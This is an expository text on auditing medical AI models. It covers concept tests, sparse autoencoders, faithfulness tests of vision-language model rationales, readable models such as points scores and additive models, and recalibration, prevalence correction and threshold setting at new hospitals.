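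Melanoma classifiers trained on the real labels responded about four times as strongly to pigmentation as networks trained on shuffled labels, after adjusting for differences in the spread of their scores. In 15 classifiers trained on one collection, turning the pigmentation control from lowest to highest raised the log odds of melanoma by 3.12 on average, enough to raise a patient's predicted risk from 10% to about 72%. The effect also appeared in all six classifiers trained on HAM10000, which fits the earlier audit by DeGrave and colleagues. The response to regression was clear in only one of those six, so it may be specific to the first collection.

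According to a second model that scored the images, the pigmentation control increased the blue-white veil even more than pigmentation, and it also altered the overall colour. A later analysis attributed similar parts of the effect to pigmentation and colour but left most of the variation unexplained. The images were only 128 pixels wide, and the result supports little more than the broad claim that these classifiers respond to darker, more irregular lesions.

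### Sparse autoencoders

TCAV can find only the features that someone thought to test. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidates from the network itself. It takes the network's internal values for an image or piece of text, x, and rewrites them as a much longer list of features, f, almost all of them zero. It then reconstructs the original values from that list:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

reconstruction = W₂f + b₂

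Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make the reconstruction close to x, while σ forces most features to zero. Researchers hope that each remaining feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a pacemaker.

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports. The researchers obtained 16,384 features and had GPT-4o, a general language model, describe nearly all of them from examples. They tested each description by having a language model use it to predict when the feature would be active in new examples. Only 288 features (1.8%) had a prediction score (F1) above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The language model saw only text, so it may have failed to describe features that respond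 to the image.

Bouzid and colleagues then increased individual features inside MAIRA-2 and compared the reports before and after. If a feature's description is right, the report should change only in the way described. Even for the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports did so. Unrelated changes were more common than intended ones. When they increased a feature described as immediate notification of findings by telephone, one new report included a collapsed lung that the original had ruled out. A description can therefore predict when a feature is active without predicting what changing it will do.

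Some other results are more favourable, but they address an easier question. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, found that ten features could recover up to 87.8% of an image model's performance on diagnostic tasks. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, found features of a chest X-ray model easier to interpret than its raw internal values. A clinician can examine ten features, but a diagnostic model that uses all the raw values may rely on information outside those ten. The auditor therefore still has to change a feature and see whether the diagnosis changes.

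*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) traced part of a fault in MedGemma-4B to a learned feature. Vision-language models sometimes give opposite answers to questions that mean the same thing, such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" The researchers collected 158 such reversals and found a feature related to the wording of the question. Removing its contribution undid 45% of the shift between yes and no on average, and changed 15% of the reversed answers back. Holding the feature fixed during normal use cut the rate of reversals by 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The feature is therefore part of the cause, but it does not explain most of the reversals.

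### Written rationales from vision-language models

Some vision-language models write out their reasoning before answering, for example that a dense mass in the right lower lobe suggests a nodule. This text explains the diagnosis only if it depends on the image and the answer depends on the text, and each dependence needs its own test.

The first can fail without any sign in the text. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes models that produced fluent, detailed and sometimes correct accounts of images they had not been given. Asking the same questions without the image, as in a test for shortcuts, can expose this. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) extends that test to five conditions: the real image, a blank one, one with its pixels shuffled, no image, and a similar-looking image chosen to mislead. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Zafar, Murali and Vashist, also counts how often a model describes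 visual findings even though its answer stays the same whatever the image.

Consistent answers don't show that a model uses the image. In *PSF-Med*, MedGemma-27B changed its answer on 9.4% of reworded questions about whether a finding was present, compared with 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. But the larger model gave the same answer with a blank image 85.0% of the time, and the smaller one 66.4%. These percentages need a baseline, because if a model answered no to 80% of questions both with and without the image, the two sets of answers would agree 68% of the time even if they were otherwise unrelated. It also helps to swap in another patient's X-ray, which changed 19.6% of the larger model's answers and 30.8% of the smaller one's.

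In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They changed one clinical detail in that reasoning, such as left to right or present to absent, and checked whether the answer changed to the one the edited text implied. They tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma on 1,000 questions each about X-rays and other scans. The model received each edited text once as outside evidence and once in place of its own reasoning, with only the answer left to complete.

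| Answers that followed the edit | Edit given as outside evidence | Edit placed in the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% | 73.5% |
| MedGemma | 55.9% | 61.6% |

An auditor who used only the first method would conclude that LLaVA-Med mostly ignores its stated reasoning, whereas the second method suggests that it mostly follows it. Bhowal and Mahanta consider the second method a stronger test because the model can't treat the edited reasoning as another person's claim. However, the second method requires control over the text the model is continuing, which suppliers of closed products may not allow. Both models were least likely to follow an edit that swapped left and right, so a report could describe one side of the body and draw its conclusion about the other.

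Even a score of 100% would not mean that the rationale was a true account of the diagnosis. When the researchers replaced the image with a plain grey one, both models followed the text more. A model could invent a finding that has no basis in the patient, write it down and then base its answer on it.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* tests closed models such as ChatGPT and Gemini using only questions and answers. One test removes parts of the stated reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and another checks whether the order of the answer options affects the model's choice. A hospital could run similar tests on a product whose internal values it can't see.

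### A sequence for an auditor

The audit should begin with a specific claim about the learned rule that could turn out to be false. For example, "the classifier gives a lower melanoma score when the same lesion looks pinker" can be tested, but "the classifier uses colour" is too vague. The idea may come from a heatmap, a counterfactual image, a sparse-autoencoder feature or a clinician who has looked through the errors. Before the test, the auditor should write down the claim and the size of change that would matter to patients.

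The auditor next changes that one feature of the input. Suppose a clinic has two examination rooms, and photographs from the second are slightly pinker. The auditor measures the difference, then makes one copy of each image from the first room pinker by that amount and another copy less pink by the same amount. For comparison, the auditor also makes a change that should have no effect, such as saving each image again at the same quality. If the claim is right, the pinker copies should score lower than the originals and the less pink copies should score higher. A clinician should check a sample of the edited images to make sure the lesions themselves still look the same.

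Then the auditor measures how much each image's score changes and counts the scores that cross the clinic's threshold. Suppose the images include 50 melanomas, and the classifier flags 45 of them before the change and 40 afterwards. The change in lighting alone has reduced sensitivity from 90% to 80%. If the same number of melanomas drop below the threshold when the images are simply saved again, the classifier is unstable, but the auditor can't conclude from the test that pinkness is the reason. An auditor who can train networks on shuffled labels, as Rahman and colleagues did, can also check how large an effect appears when there is no rule to find.

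Finally, the auditor repeats the test, with the same edit and threshold, on images from another site. If the effect appears there, it probably belongs to the learned rule and not to something peculiar to the first set of images. If it disappears or reverses, as the link between heatmaps and errors did across the NIH and Hanoi images, the auditor should limit the claim to the first site and look for what differs. In the clinic's case, a confirmed effect would justify fitting the same lamps in both rooms and testing the classifier again on new photographs from each.

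## Choosing a model whose rule can be read directly

An audit can confirm one claim about a network, such as how it responds to pinker photographs, but nobody can repeat the audit for every feature the network might use. A hospital can avoid this problem by choosing a model whose full rule an auditor can read directly. This is often practical for laboratory results and other data in tables. For images, usually only the model's last step is readable, and an ordinary network carries out the earlier steps.

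### Points scores and rule lists

The shortest readable models are points scores, which fit on a card. A points score gives whole-number points to a few findings, and a printed table converts the total into a risk. In a hypothetical score for patients with pneumonia, confusion might count for 2 points, fast breathing for 1 and age over 65 for 1, with each point multiplying the odds of death by 2.7. If a total of 0 means a risk of 5%, a total of 3 means 51%. An auditor can see which findings count, how much each counts and what the score leaves out.

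Doctors have written hundreds of these scores by hand, but a computer can also fit one to patient records. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes an algorithm called RiskSLIM, which chooses whole numbers between −10 and 10 to minimise

average loss + λ × (number of findings with non-zero points)

A larger λ makes the score shorter but less accurate. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary regression is quicker, but Rudin warns that it tends to produce less accurate scores.

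A rule list is a chain of if-then statements, each of which applies only to people whom the rules above it did not cover. Rudin gives one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, then for anyone with more than three earlier offences, and predicts no arrest for everybody else. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data, whereas people wrote the similar-looking rules in MYCIN. CORELS also penalises each rule it adds, so with a penalty of 0.01 it adds a rule only if that reduces the training error by at least one percentage point.

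### Additive models and one patient's score

The hypothetical points score treats a patient of 66 and one of 96 alike. A generalised additive model replaces the points with a curve for each finding, and it can include terms for pairs of findings:

log odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for finding j, and fᵢⱼ is the extra contribution of findings i and j together. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms. An auditor can view each curve as a graph and each pair term as a heat map.

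Suppose a model of this kind predicts the risk of death for an 86-year-old with pneumonia. The numbers are invented for illustration:

| Term | Patient's value | Contribution to log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (10% risk) | −2.20 |
| Age | 86 | +0.35 |
| Asthma | Yes | −0.40 |
| Breathing rate | 40 a minute | +0.60 |
| Blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test | Raised | +0.45 |
| Age and breathing rate together | 86 and 40 | +0.10 |
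| Total | | −1.10 |

The predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^1.10), or 25%. Anyone can check the sum, and a clinician would probably question the asthma term, since asthma shouldn't make pneumonia less dangerous.

### The asthma term

In the 1990s, an American project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. On one of its datasets, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. Another method learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. People with asthma also tend to seek care sooner, according to slides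 by Caruana (2017). A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatic patients home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk of death.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have corrected this, for instance by retraining without the asthma column, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the same pattern, but only through a single weight, which they could change.

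Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to 14,199 patients from the same project, using 46 findings and 10 pairs of findings. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph. Two other graphs showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the risk, probably for similar reasons. The original project had not noticed these two patterns. The graph for heart rate revealed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the data used zero for normal values.

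A clinician can delete the asthma term or change it. In the worked example, deleting it raises the patient's risk from 25% to 33%, and changing it to +0.40 raises the risk to 43%. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves their average log odds unchanged.

This model predicted prognosis, since every patient already had pneumonia. The pattern was true in the data, so internal validation would have supported the asthma term, and correcting it could lower the measured accuracy. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unedited model good for a health insurer, which needs to forecast deaths under usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment.

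Even then, an edited value such as +0.40 is a clinician's judgement that the records can't test, because they don't show how many asthmatic patients would have died at home. Clinicians would also edit only the terms that look wrong. Very fast breathing probably leads to intensive care too, and if so, its curve understates the danger for a patient sent home. But that curve rises, as a clinician would expect, so nobody would think to change it.

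Related findings can also preserve part of a pattern after its term is deleted. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, using an additive model to identify people who reported a past heart attack in an American health survey. At a single threshold, the model detected about 75% of the women who had reported one and 89% of the men. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five runs. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced it only to 4.3 points, so the rest must come from other answers that differ between men and women. Setting a separate threshold for each sex reduced the gap to 1.3 points. This worked about as well for XGBoost, an unreadable model made of many decision trees, so narrowing the gap didn't require a readable model, although reading the additive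 model helped the researchers see where sex entered.

### Finding heart failure in two hospitals' notes

In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025) published the main coefficients of a logistic regression, which they trained at each of two Boston hospitals and tested at the other. The inputs were counts of words and phrases in 2,800 clinical notes, diagnosis codes and medications. The reference standard was whether a person reading the note thought its writer had affirmed a diagnosis of congestive heart failure (CHF). The model therefore finds patients whose diagnosis a clinician has already recorded, which is easier than making the diagnosis.

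| Word, phrase or code | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| "CHF" | 2.39 |
| "congestive heart failure" | 1.89 |
| "CHF father" | −1.15 |
| "no CHF" | −0.72 |
| I50, the diagnosis code for heart failure | 0.68 |
| "with congestive heart failure" | −0.60 |
| Square brackets before "CHF" | −0.54 |
| Round brackets before "congestive heart failure" | 0.52 |

Most of these are easy to understand. "CHF father", for example, comes from notes about family history. But "with congestive heart failure" also counts against the diagnosis, which seems odd. Sumsion and colleagues attribute this to overlap between phrases. Any note that contains the longer phrase also contains "congestive heart failure", so if the inputs are raw counts, the two terms together add 1.89 − 0.60 = 1.29 to the log odds.

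This is a general problem with reading a model term by term. When findings occur together, the fitting procedure can divide their effect in many ways that give almost the same predictions, so a single coefficient may have a misleading size or even the wrong sign. Caruana and colleagues make the same point about curves, which can change when someone adds or removes a related finding and refits the model. An auditor can deal with much of this by adding up the terms for findings that occur together, as above, and by refitting the model on different samples of patients to see which terms stay the same. Terms that change a lot do not support a claim about any one finding, although their total may still be reliable.

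The brackets come from questionnaires in the notes. Square brackets lower the score and round ones raise it, so a hospital whose forms use brackets differently could get different results. An auditor can spot this problem by reading the list and comparing it with the local forms.

The model trained at Massachusetts General Hospital had an AUC of 0.927 at Beth Israel Deaconess, and the model trained at Beth Israel Deaconess had an AUC of 0.968 at Massachusetts General. Both are good results, though the hospitals are in the same city. Sumsion and colleagues also estimate an error rate of 1.6% in the general hospital population. That can't be right, because they combined four groups whose error rates were all between 7.4% and 9.4%. They weighted each group by how common heart failure was within it. Weighting by group size gives about 8.5%.

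### Networks with a readable last step

An additive model needs a table of named features, which an X-ray image doesn't provide. In the pneumonia study, the inputs included chest X-ray findings, such as fluid around the lung, that were already recorded as present or absent. A concept bottleneck model uses a network to convert the image into scores for such findings, which clinicians can name, and a simpler model calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 and tested it on knee X-rays, among other tasks.

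For each patient, the auditor sees the concept scores and how much each one contributed to the diagnosis. A clinician who disagrees with a score, such as the one for narrowing of the joint, can correct it and recalculate the diagnosis. The auditor still can't read how the network gets from pixels to concepts. Developers also need training images labelled for every concept.

A concept score can contain more information than its name suggests. Suppose a network gives a mole 0.91 for "irregular border" at one hospital and 0.93 at another. Both scores mean that the border is irregular, but if melanoma is more common at the second hospital, the diagnostic step can use the small difference as a sign of cancer. In 2021 Mahinpei and colleagues showed that models could predict a label from the scores of concepts that should not have helped. Developers can reduce this leakage by training the concept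 network and the diagnostic step separately and passing only "present" or "absent" between them, though accuracy may fall. An auditor can test for leakage by replacing the network's scores with clinicians' labels for the same concepts. If accuracy drops sharply and those labels are reliable, the diagnosis probably depended on extra information in the scores.

Prototype networks compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. Rudin describes one that Chen, Li and colleagues built to identify birds. During training, the network selects patches that are typical of each species, such as the head or throat of a sparrow. For a new photograph, it finds the most similar area for each prototype and calculates

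score for a species = Σ (weight of prototype × similarity to prototype)

A medical version might compare a patch of a mammogram with patches from earlier cancers, called prototypes. The auditor sees the matching patches and the similarities and weights used to calculate the score. But the network still calculates similarity from internal features that nobody can read, so two patches may match because of their image texture when a doctor would assume they matched because of the tumour's edge. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that compressing an image could change its similarity to the prototypes, even though people may hardly notice the compression.

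The auditor can test what the network's similarity scores depend on by changing one property of an image patch, such as its brightness or sharpness, and measuring how the score changes. Doctors can also judge, without seeing the scores, whether pairs of patches show the same finding. If they often disagree with the network, the prototypes do not explain its diagnoses in terms a doctor can use.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

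Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models, and that explaining a black box afterward is a poor substitute. She uses "black box" for both models that are too complicated to follow and models that a company keeps secret.

Rudin's main argument is that any simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and the clinician may not know which patients those are. Even an explanation that agreed for every patient might use different information from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that it may instead depend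 on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

She also points out that people have to combine a score with facts outside the database. A doctor who knows that a patient has just stopped taking a medicine needs to know whether the score already includes this, and can check if the model is readable. Typing errors are also more likely when a model needs many inputs. COMPAS needs more than 130, and if each had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error.

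Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate on structured data with meaningful columns. On data from Florida, the three-rule list predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. Being able to read a model can also help researchers improve it. In a project on New York's electricity grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, but understanding the results helped the researchers find and correct problems in the data, which improved performance more.

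Rudin suggests a reason for this. A finite dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. That makes a simple model worth looking for, but doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular disease.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) provides evidence against Rudin's position. It found that predictors built from a black box's explanations were nearly as accurate as the black box itself, and concluded that explaining an accurate black box gives up little of what a readable model would have shown. However, Rudin's objection about COMPAS still applies, because a predictor can be nearly as accurate as a model while using different information. Chapagai and colleagues' study of chest X-ray heatmaps also supports her doubts,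 since the heatmaps hardly helped identify wrong flags.

Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well. She also makes a weaker proposal, that suppliers should have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A hospital can already ask for those accuracy figures before it buys.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs on tables

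The broadest comparison is a review of 430 datasets from 143 papers in medicine and other fields, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025). Neither generalised additive models nor neural networks were consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more columns, but this advantage narrowed over time. Results within each paper also tended to agree, which suggests that much depended on how the researchers fitted the models.

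Individual studies show how large the difference can be. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared their additive model with nine others on data from 442,067 survey respondents. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) compared a transparent score for the risk of falling in hospital with XGBoost. The last column of the table gives 1 − AUC for the two models.

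| Task | Readable model's AUC | Best other model's AUC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past heart attack, survey | 0.843 | 0.844 | 15.7% and 15.6% |
| Data in *Evaluating Explanation Methods* | 0.900 | 0.917 | 10.0% and 8.3% |
| Falls in hospital | 0.91 | 0.94 | 9% and 6% |

The loss in performance was negligible in the survey, but the fall-risk score put 50% more pairs in the wrong order. The survey result is less surprising given that even plain logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.841, which left little for a more complicated model to add. The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Removing two columns that often follow from a heart attack, a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest CT scan, lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05.

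Newer networks may widen the gap. Tabular foundation models train on many tables and can then make predictions on a new one with little or no further training. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) ranks 37 methods on the 51 datasets of *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, using Elo ratings like those in chess. The best foundation model scored 1,850 and the best linear model 1,033, which implies the foundation model would win about 99% of direct comparisons. But Elo ratings ignore the size of each win, so a lead of 0.003 in AUC counts as much as a lead of 0.3. The gap may also be smaller for an additive model with curves, which is more flexible than a linear model.

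Hospital data give a more mixed picture. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* tested models on eight hospital datasets. TabPFN, a foundation model, and CatBoost, another method based on many decision trees, were among the best. Most other deep-learning models were unstable and sometimes did worse than simple ones. In *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, TabPFN had no consistent advantage over older methods. This gives reason to doubt that a hospital needs the newest network, but it doesn't show that a readable model would do as well, because many of the older methods are also unreadable.

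Rudin's claim therefore holds fairly well for tabular data, but with exceptions large enough that a hospital should check. This takes little extra work, because the hospital can fit an additive model to the network's training data and test it on the same patients.

Some additive models are also hard to read. Caruana and colleagues fitted one with more than 4,000 terms to predict readmission to hospital. Its AUC was 0.783, almost the same as the best unreadable model's, but nobody could study every graph, so they showed the terms that contributed most to each patient's risk. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the graphs for pairs of findings are often too irregular to compare with medical knowledge. Restricting each pair to a simple smooth shape gave accuracy comparable to standard additive models on six datasets, though somewhat below models with unrestricted pairs. Accuracy comparisons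 should therefore use a version of the model that clinicians can read.

### How much it costs on images

Rudin makes a weaker claim about images, that developers can build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy. She cites prototype networks that were about as accurate as the networks they came from. These were tested on identifying birds, a favourable task because experts know which parts distinguish the species and photographs usually show them clearly. Signs of disease may be faint, spread over the whole image or not yet named. A concept model can't use a sign that is missing from its list of concepts unless information about the sign leaks through another concept.

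The 2025 and 2026 comparisons on tabular data don't answer this question. The closest recent evidence is a sparse-autoencoder study by Wesp and colleagues, in which ten features recovered only part of an image model's diagnostic performance. Those features came from the network, however, and were not concepts chosen by clinicians. On clinical notes, Sumsion and colleagues found that word counts did better than the language model RoBERTa (AUC 0.968 against 0.866), but they didn't train RoBERTa further on those notes, so the comparison probably understates what deep learning can do.

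Readable networks have not been proven to be nearly as accurate as ordinary ones on medical images. As with foundation models, a fair test would train a readable and an ordinary network on the same images and compare them at another hospital. A slightly less accurate readable network may still be worth using if seeing its concepts lets clinicians correct enough of its mistakes to make up the difference.

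### Readable rules on new patients

A readable rule can be wrong for new patients in the same ways as an unreadable one. In the pneumonia data, a blood urea nitrogen value of zero usually meant nobody had measured it. The model gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked well. At a hospital that tests everyone, no patient would get this reduction, so the model could overestimate the risk of healthy patients. The asthma term would also fail at a hospital that did not send asthmatic patients to intensive care.

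An auditor who can read the model can look for terms that depend on how a hospital works, such as missing tests, questionnaire brackets or earlier treatment, and ask whether the new hospital works the same way. The answers can guide the local test but can't replace it, because they don't show how many patients the model will misclassify.

When Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their models, unchanged, to the following year's survey, AUC changed by no more than 0.002, whether or not a model's rule could be read directly. This was a much easier test than applying the models at another hospital, because the 2023 respondents came from the same national survey and had answered the same core questions.

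## Adjusting the model to local patients

When a model does badly in a local test, the hospital may be able to correct it instead of abandoning it. The remedies range from changing one number to retraining the network. Which one will help depends mainly on whether the model still ranks local patients well.

| Remedy | Fault it can correct | Local data needed | Changes the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
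| New threshold | Too many missed cases or false alarms, despite good ranking | Labelled cases, especially of diseased patients | No |
| Prevalence correction | The disease is more or less common than in training | An estimate of local prevalence | No |
| Recalibration | Predicted risks are too high, too low or too extreme | Labelled cases, ideally 100 or more with the disease | No |
| Fine-tuning | Poor ranking because local patients or images look different | Hundreds or thousands of labelled cases | Yes |
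| Retraining on several sites | A training population that was too narrow | Labelled cases from every site | Yes |
| Rejection | Poor ranking that the hospital can't repair | The results of the local test | Not applicable |

A new threshold only changes where the hospital divides the ranked patients. A prevalence correction or a recalibration changes the scores, but it applies the same increasing formula to all of them, so a patient who scored above another still does. AUC depends only on this order, so none of these three remedies can improve it. (If the hospital uses a different formula for each scanner, patients from different scanners can change places.)

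### Correcting for disease frequency

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with findings x has the disease are

odds = [P(x | disease) / P(x | no disease)] × [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the prevalence. If diseased patients look the same in both places, and so do disease-free patients, the first bracket is the same at both hospitals. Dividing the equation for the new hospital by the equation for the old one removes it:

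new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

Suppose a pneumonia model was trained at 34% prevalence, roughly that of Mount Sinai, and will be used where prevalence is 1%, as in Indiana. The ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old is (0.01/0.99) / (0.34/0.66), or about 1/51. A prediction of 50% means odds of 1, and multiplying by the ratio gives odds of 1/51, a risk of about 2%. A prediction of 90% becomes 15%. Clinicians who want to scan anyone with a true risk of at least 10% should therefore scan patients whose uncorrected prediction is at least 85%.

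The hospital needs no labelled images for this adjustment, but both prevalences must be correct. If local prevalence is actually 2%, the prediction of 50% should become almost 4%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* lists season and patient selection among the common causes of a change in prevalence, so an estimate made in summer may be wrong by winter.

The old prevalence must be the one used to train the network, which may differ from the prevalence at the training hospital. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a mammography model on batches of 20 images with cancer and 60 without, a prevalence of 25%. Only about 2% of the images in their collection came from breasts with cancer. Using 2% as the old prevalence in the formula would make the resulting odds about 15 times too high. Shafie and colleagues treat the model's outputs as scores,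 not as probabilities of cancer.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) points out that research has concentrated on training methods and network designs and given little attention to prevalence. Correcting for a change in prevalence is easy, but the correction assumes that images with the disease, and images without it, look the same at both hospitals. This assumption often fails. For example, a screening clinic may see earlier, fainter disease than a hospital ward. If the assumption holds, sensitivity and specificity at the old threshold will be the same at both hospitals, which can be tested on labelled local cases.

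A hospital without labels can make a rougher check by counting flags. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity should flag 10.8% of patients at 1% prevalence. If it flags 30%, either prevalence is about 25% or the model's error rates are different on these patients. Seeing the expected number of flags is weaker evidence that the model works, because a fall in sensitivity hardly changes the total when the disease is rare.

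### Recalibrating the slope and intercept

Recalibration uses the line that measures calibration in a local test, but as a correction:

corrected log odds = a + b × (log odds predicted by the model)

The hospital fits a and b to the outcomes of local patients by logistic regression, then applies the formula to each new patient's prediction. With a = −1 and b = 0.6, a prediction of 90% becomes 58%, one of 50% becomes 27% and one of 10% becomes 9%. Here the slope b pulls predictions towards 50%, and a lowers them all.

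The prevalence correction is the special case in which b is 1 and a is the logarithm of the ratio of odds (−3.9 in the pneumonia example). Recalibration estimates a from patients' outcomes, so it also corrects errors unrelated to prevalence, but it needs far more data. The 95% interval for the corrected odds extends by a factor of at least 1.5 in each direction with 20 diseased patients, and can be as narrow as a factor of 1.2 with 100. A hospital with few cases should usually fix b at 1 and estimate only a.

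### Choosing a new threshold

If the predicted risks are well calibrated, the model can use the clinicians' decision threshold. Many products give a score that isn't a probability, so the hospital has to choose a threshold by comparing the errors that different thresholds produce on labelled cases. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* compares two thresholds for the same program. At the developer's threshold of 10, the program flagged 282 of 318 breasts with cancer (88.7%), about the same as the average human reader (87.5%). At 4.5, where its specificity matched the average reader's, it flagged 293 (92.1%).

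One threshold may not suit every machine in a screening programme. *Performance of federated versus centralized learning for mammography classification* reports that a single threshold produced many false alarms on scanned film mammograms, even though the model ranked them adequately. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found a similar problem with a commercial program, ProFound AI. They ran it on 22,673 mammograms from three machines in a Swiss screening programme, first with a threshold of 23 for all three machines, then with a separate threshold for each.

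| Machine | Cancers | Two radiologists' sensitivity | Flagged and sensitivity at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged and sensitivity at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 83.8% | 23.5%, 90.5% | 37 | 12.9%, 87.8% |
| Philips | 35 | 94.3% | 5.0%, 65.7% | 16 | 8.4%, 77.1% |
| GE | 21 | 95.2% | 22.7%, 90.5% | 30 | 17.2%, 90.5% |

Separate thresholds reduced the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, and overall sensitivity rose from 83.8% to 85.4%. The program still did poorly on images from the Philips machine, where it missed 8 of 35 cancers at the new threshold, whereas two radiologists had missed 2. Blum and colleagues suspect that the developer trained the program on too few images from this machine, and they regard withdrawing the program from a machine as a legitimate response.

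They chose each threshold to maximise the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity. In their data, one point of sensitivity is about 1.3 cancers and one point of specificity is about 225 healthy women, so one missed cancer counts as much as 173 false alarms. Clinicians might accept that ratio, but it came from the numbers of cancers and healthy women in the sample, and nobody had judged the harms.

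The choice of threshold matters most when it determines which images no radiologist will read. Shafie and colleagues set such a threshold for screening mammograms from Newfoundland and Labrador, using a model they had trained on American and Australian ones. They kept the model's weights fixed, chose the threshold on 20% of the Canadian cases and tested it on the other 80%. When they aimed to detect 98% of cancers, the model dismissed about 621 of 4,797 cases (12.95%). The confidence limit they report corresponds to one cancer among the dismissed cases, compared with about 15 if they had dismissed the same number at random. When they aimed for 95%, the model dismissed 19.87% of cases, including about five cancers.

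This is a good result for a model with an AUC of only 0.72, but the threshold was unreliable. The group used to set it contained only 30 cancers, so detecting 98% of them meant detecting all 30, and the lowest score among them fixed the threshold. A threshold set this way has a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of detecting fewer than 98% of cancers in future patients. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 149 patients with cancer (0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05). For a target of 90%, 29 would be enough.

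### When the ranking has failed

A new threshold can't help if healthy and diseased patients get the same scores. Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*. They used four pathology foundation models to build classifiers for breast tissue slides, trained the classifiers on BRACS, a public collection, and set thresholds to catch at least 94% of slides with cancer or atypia (abnormal growth that may lead to surgery). On BRACS slides, the classifiers cleared 48% to 53% of the benign ones. At a hospital in Granada, they still caught the diseased slides but cleared only 0% to 7% of 50 benign ones.

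The mix of diagnoses did not explain this. When Hernandez and colleagues reweighted the BRACS slides to match the mix in Granada, they predicted an AUC of 0.77 to 0.83 for telling benign slides from atypical ones, but the measured AUC was 0.45 to 0.60. The benign slides from Granada had scores closer to those of diseased slides, so a prevalence correction would have rested on the false assumption that slides with the same diagnosis have similar scores in both places. The cause was probably a difference in how the two places produced their images, since another network could identify perfectly where an image came from, even from patches of fat.

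The researchers then tried several repairs. Resetting the threshold on 100 local slides did not restore the original performance, although this left only 18 slides for each test. Matching the average and spread of the image features to those of BRACS raised specificity by no more than 5 percentage points for three of the four models. Standardising the colours lowered specificity from 22% to 15% in a second outside collection.

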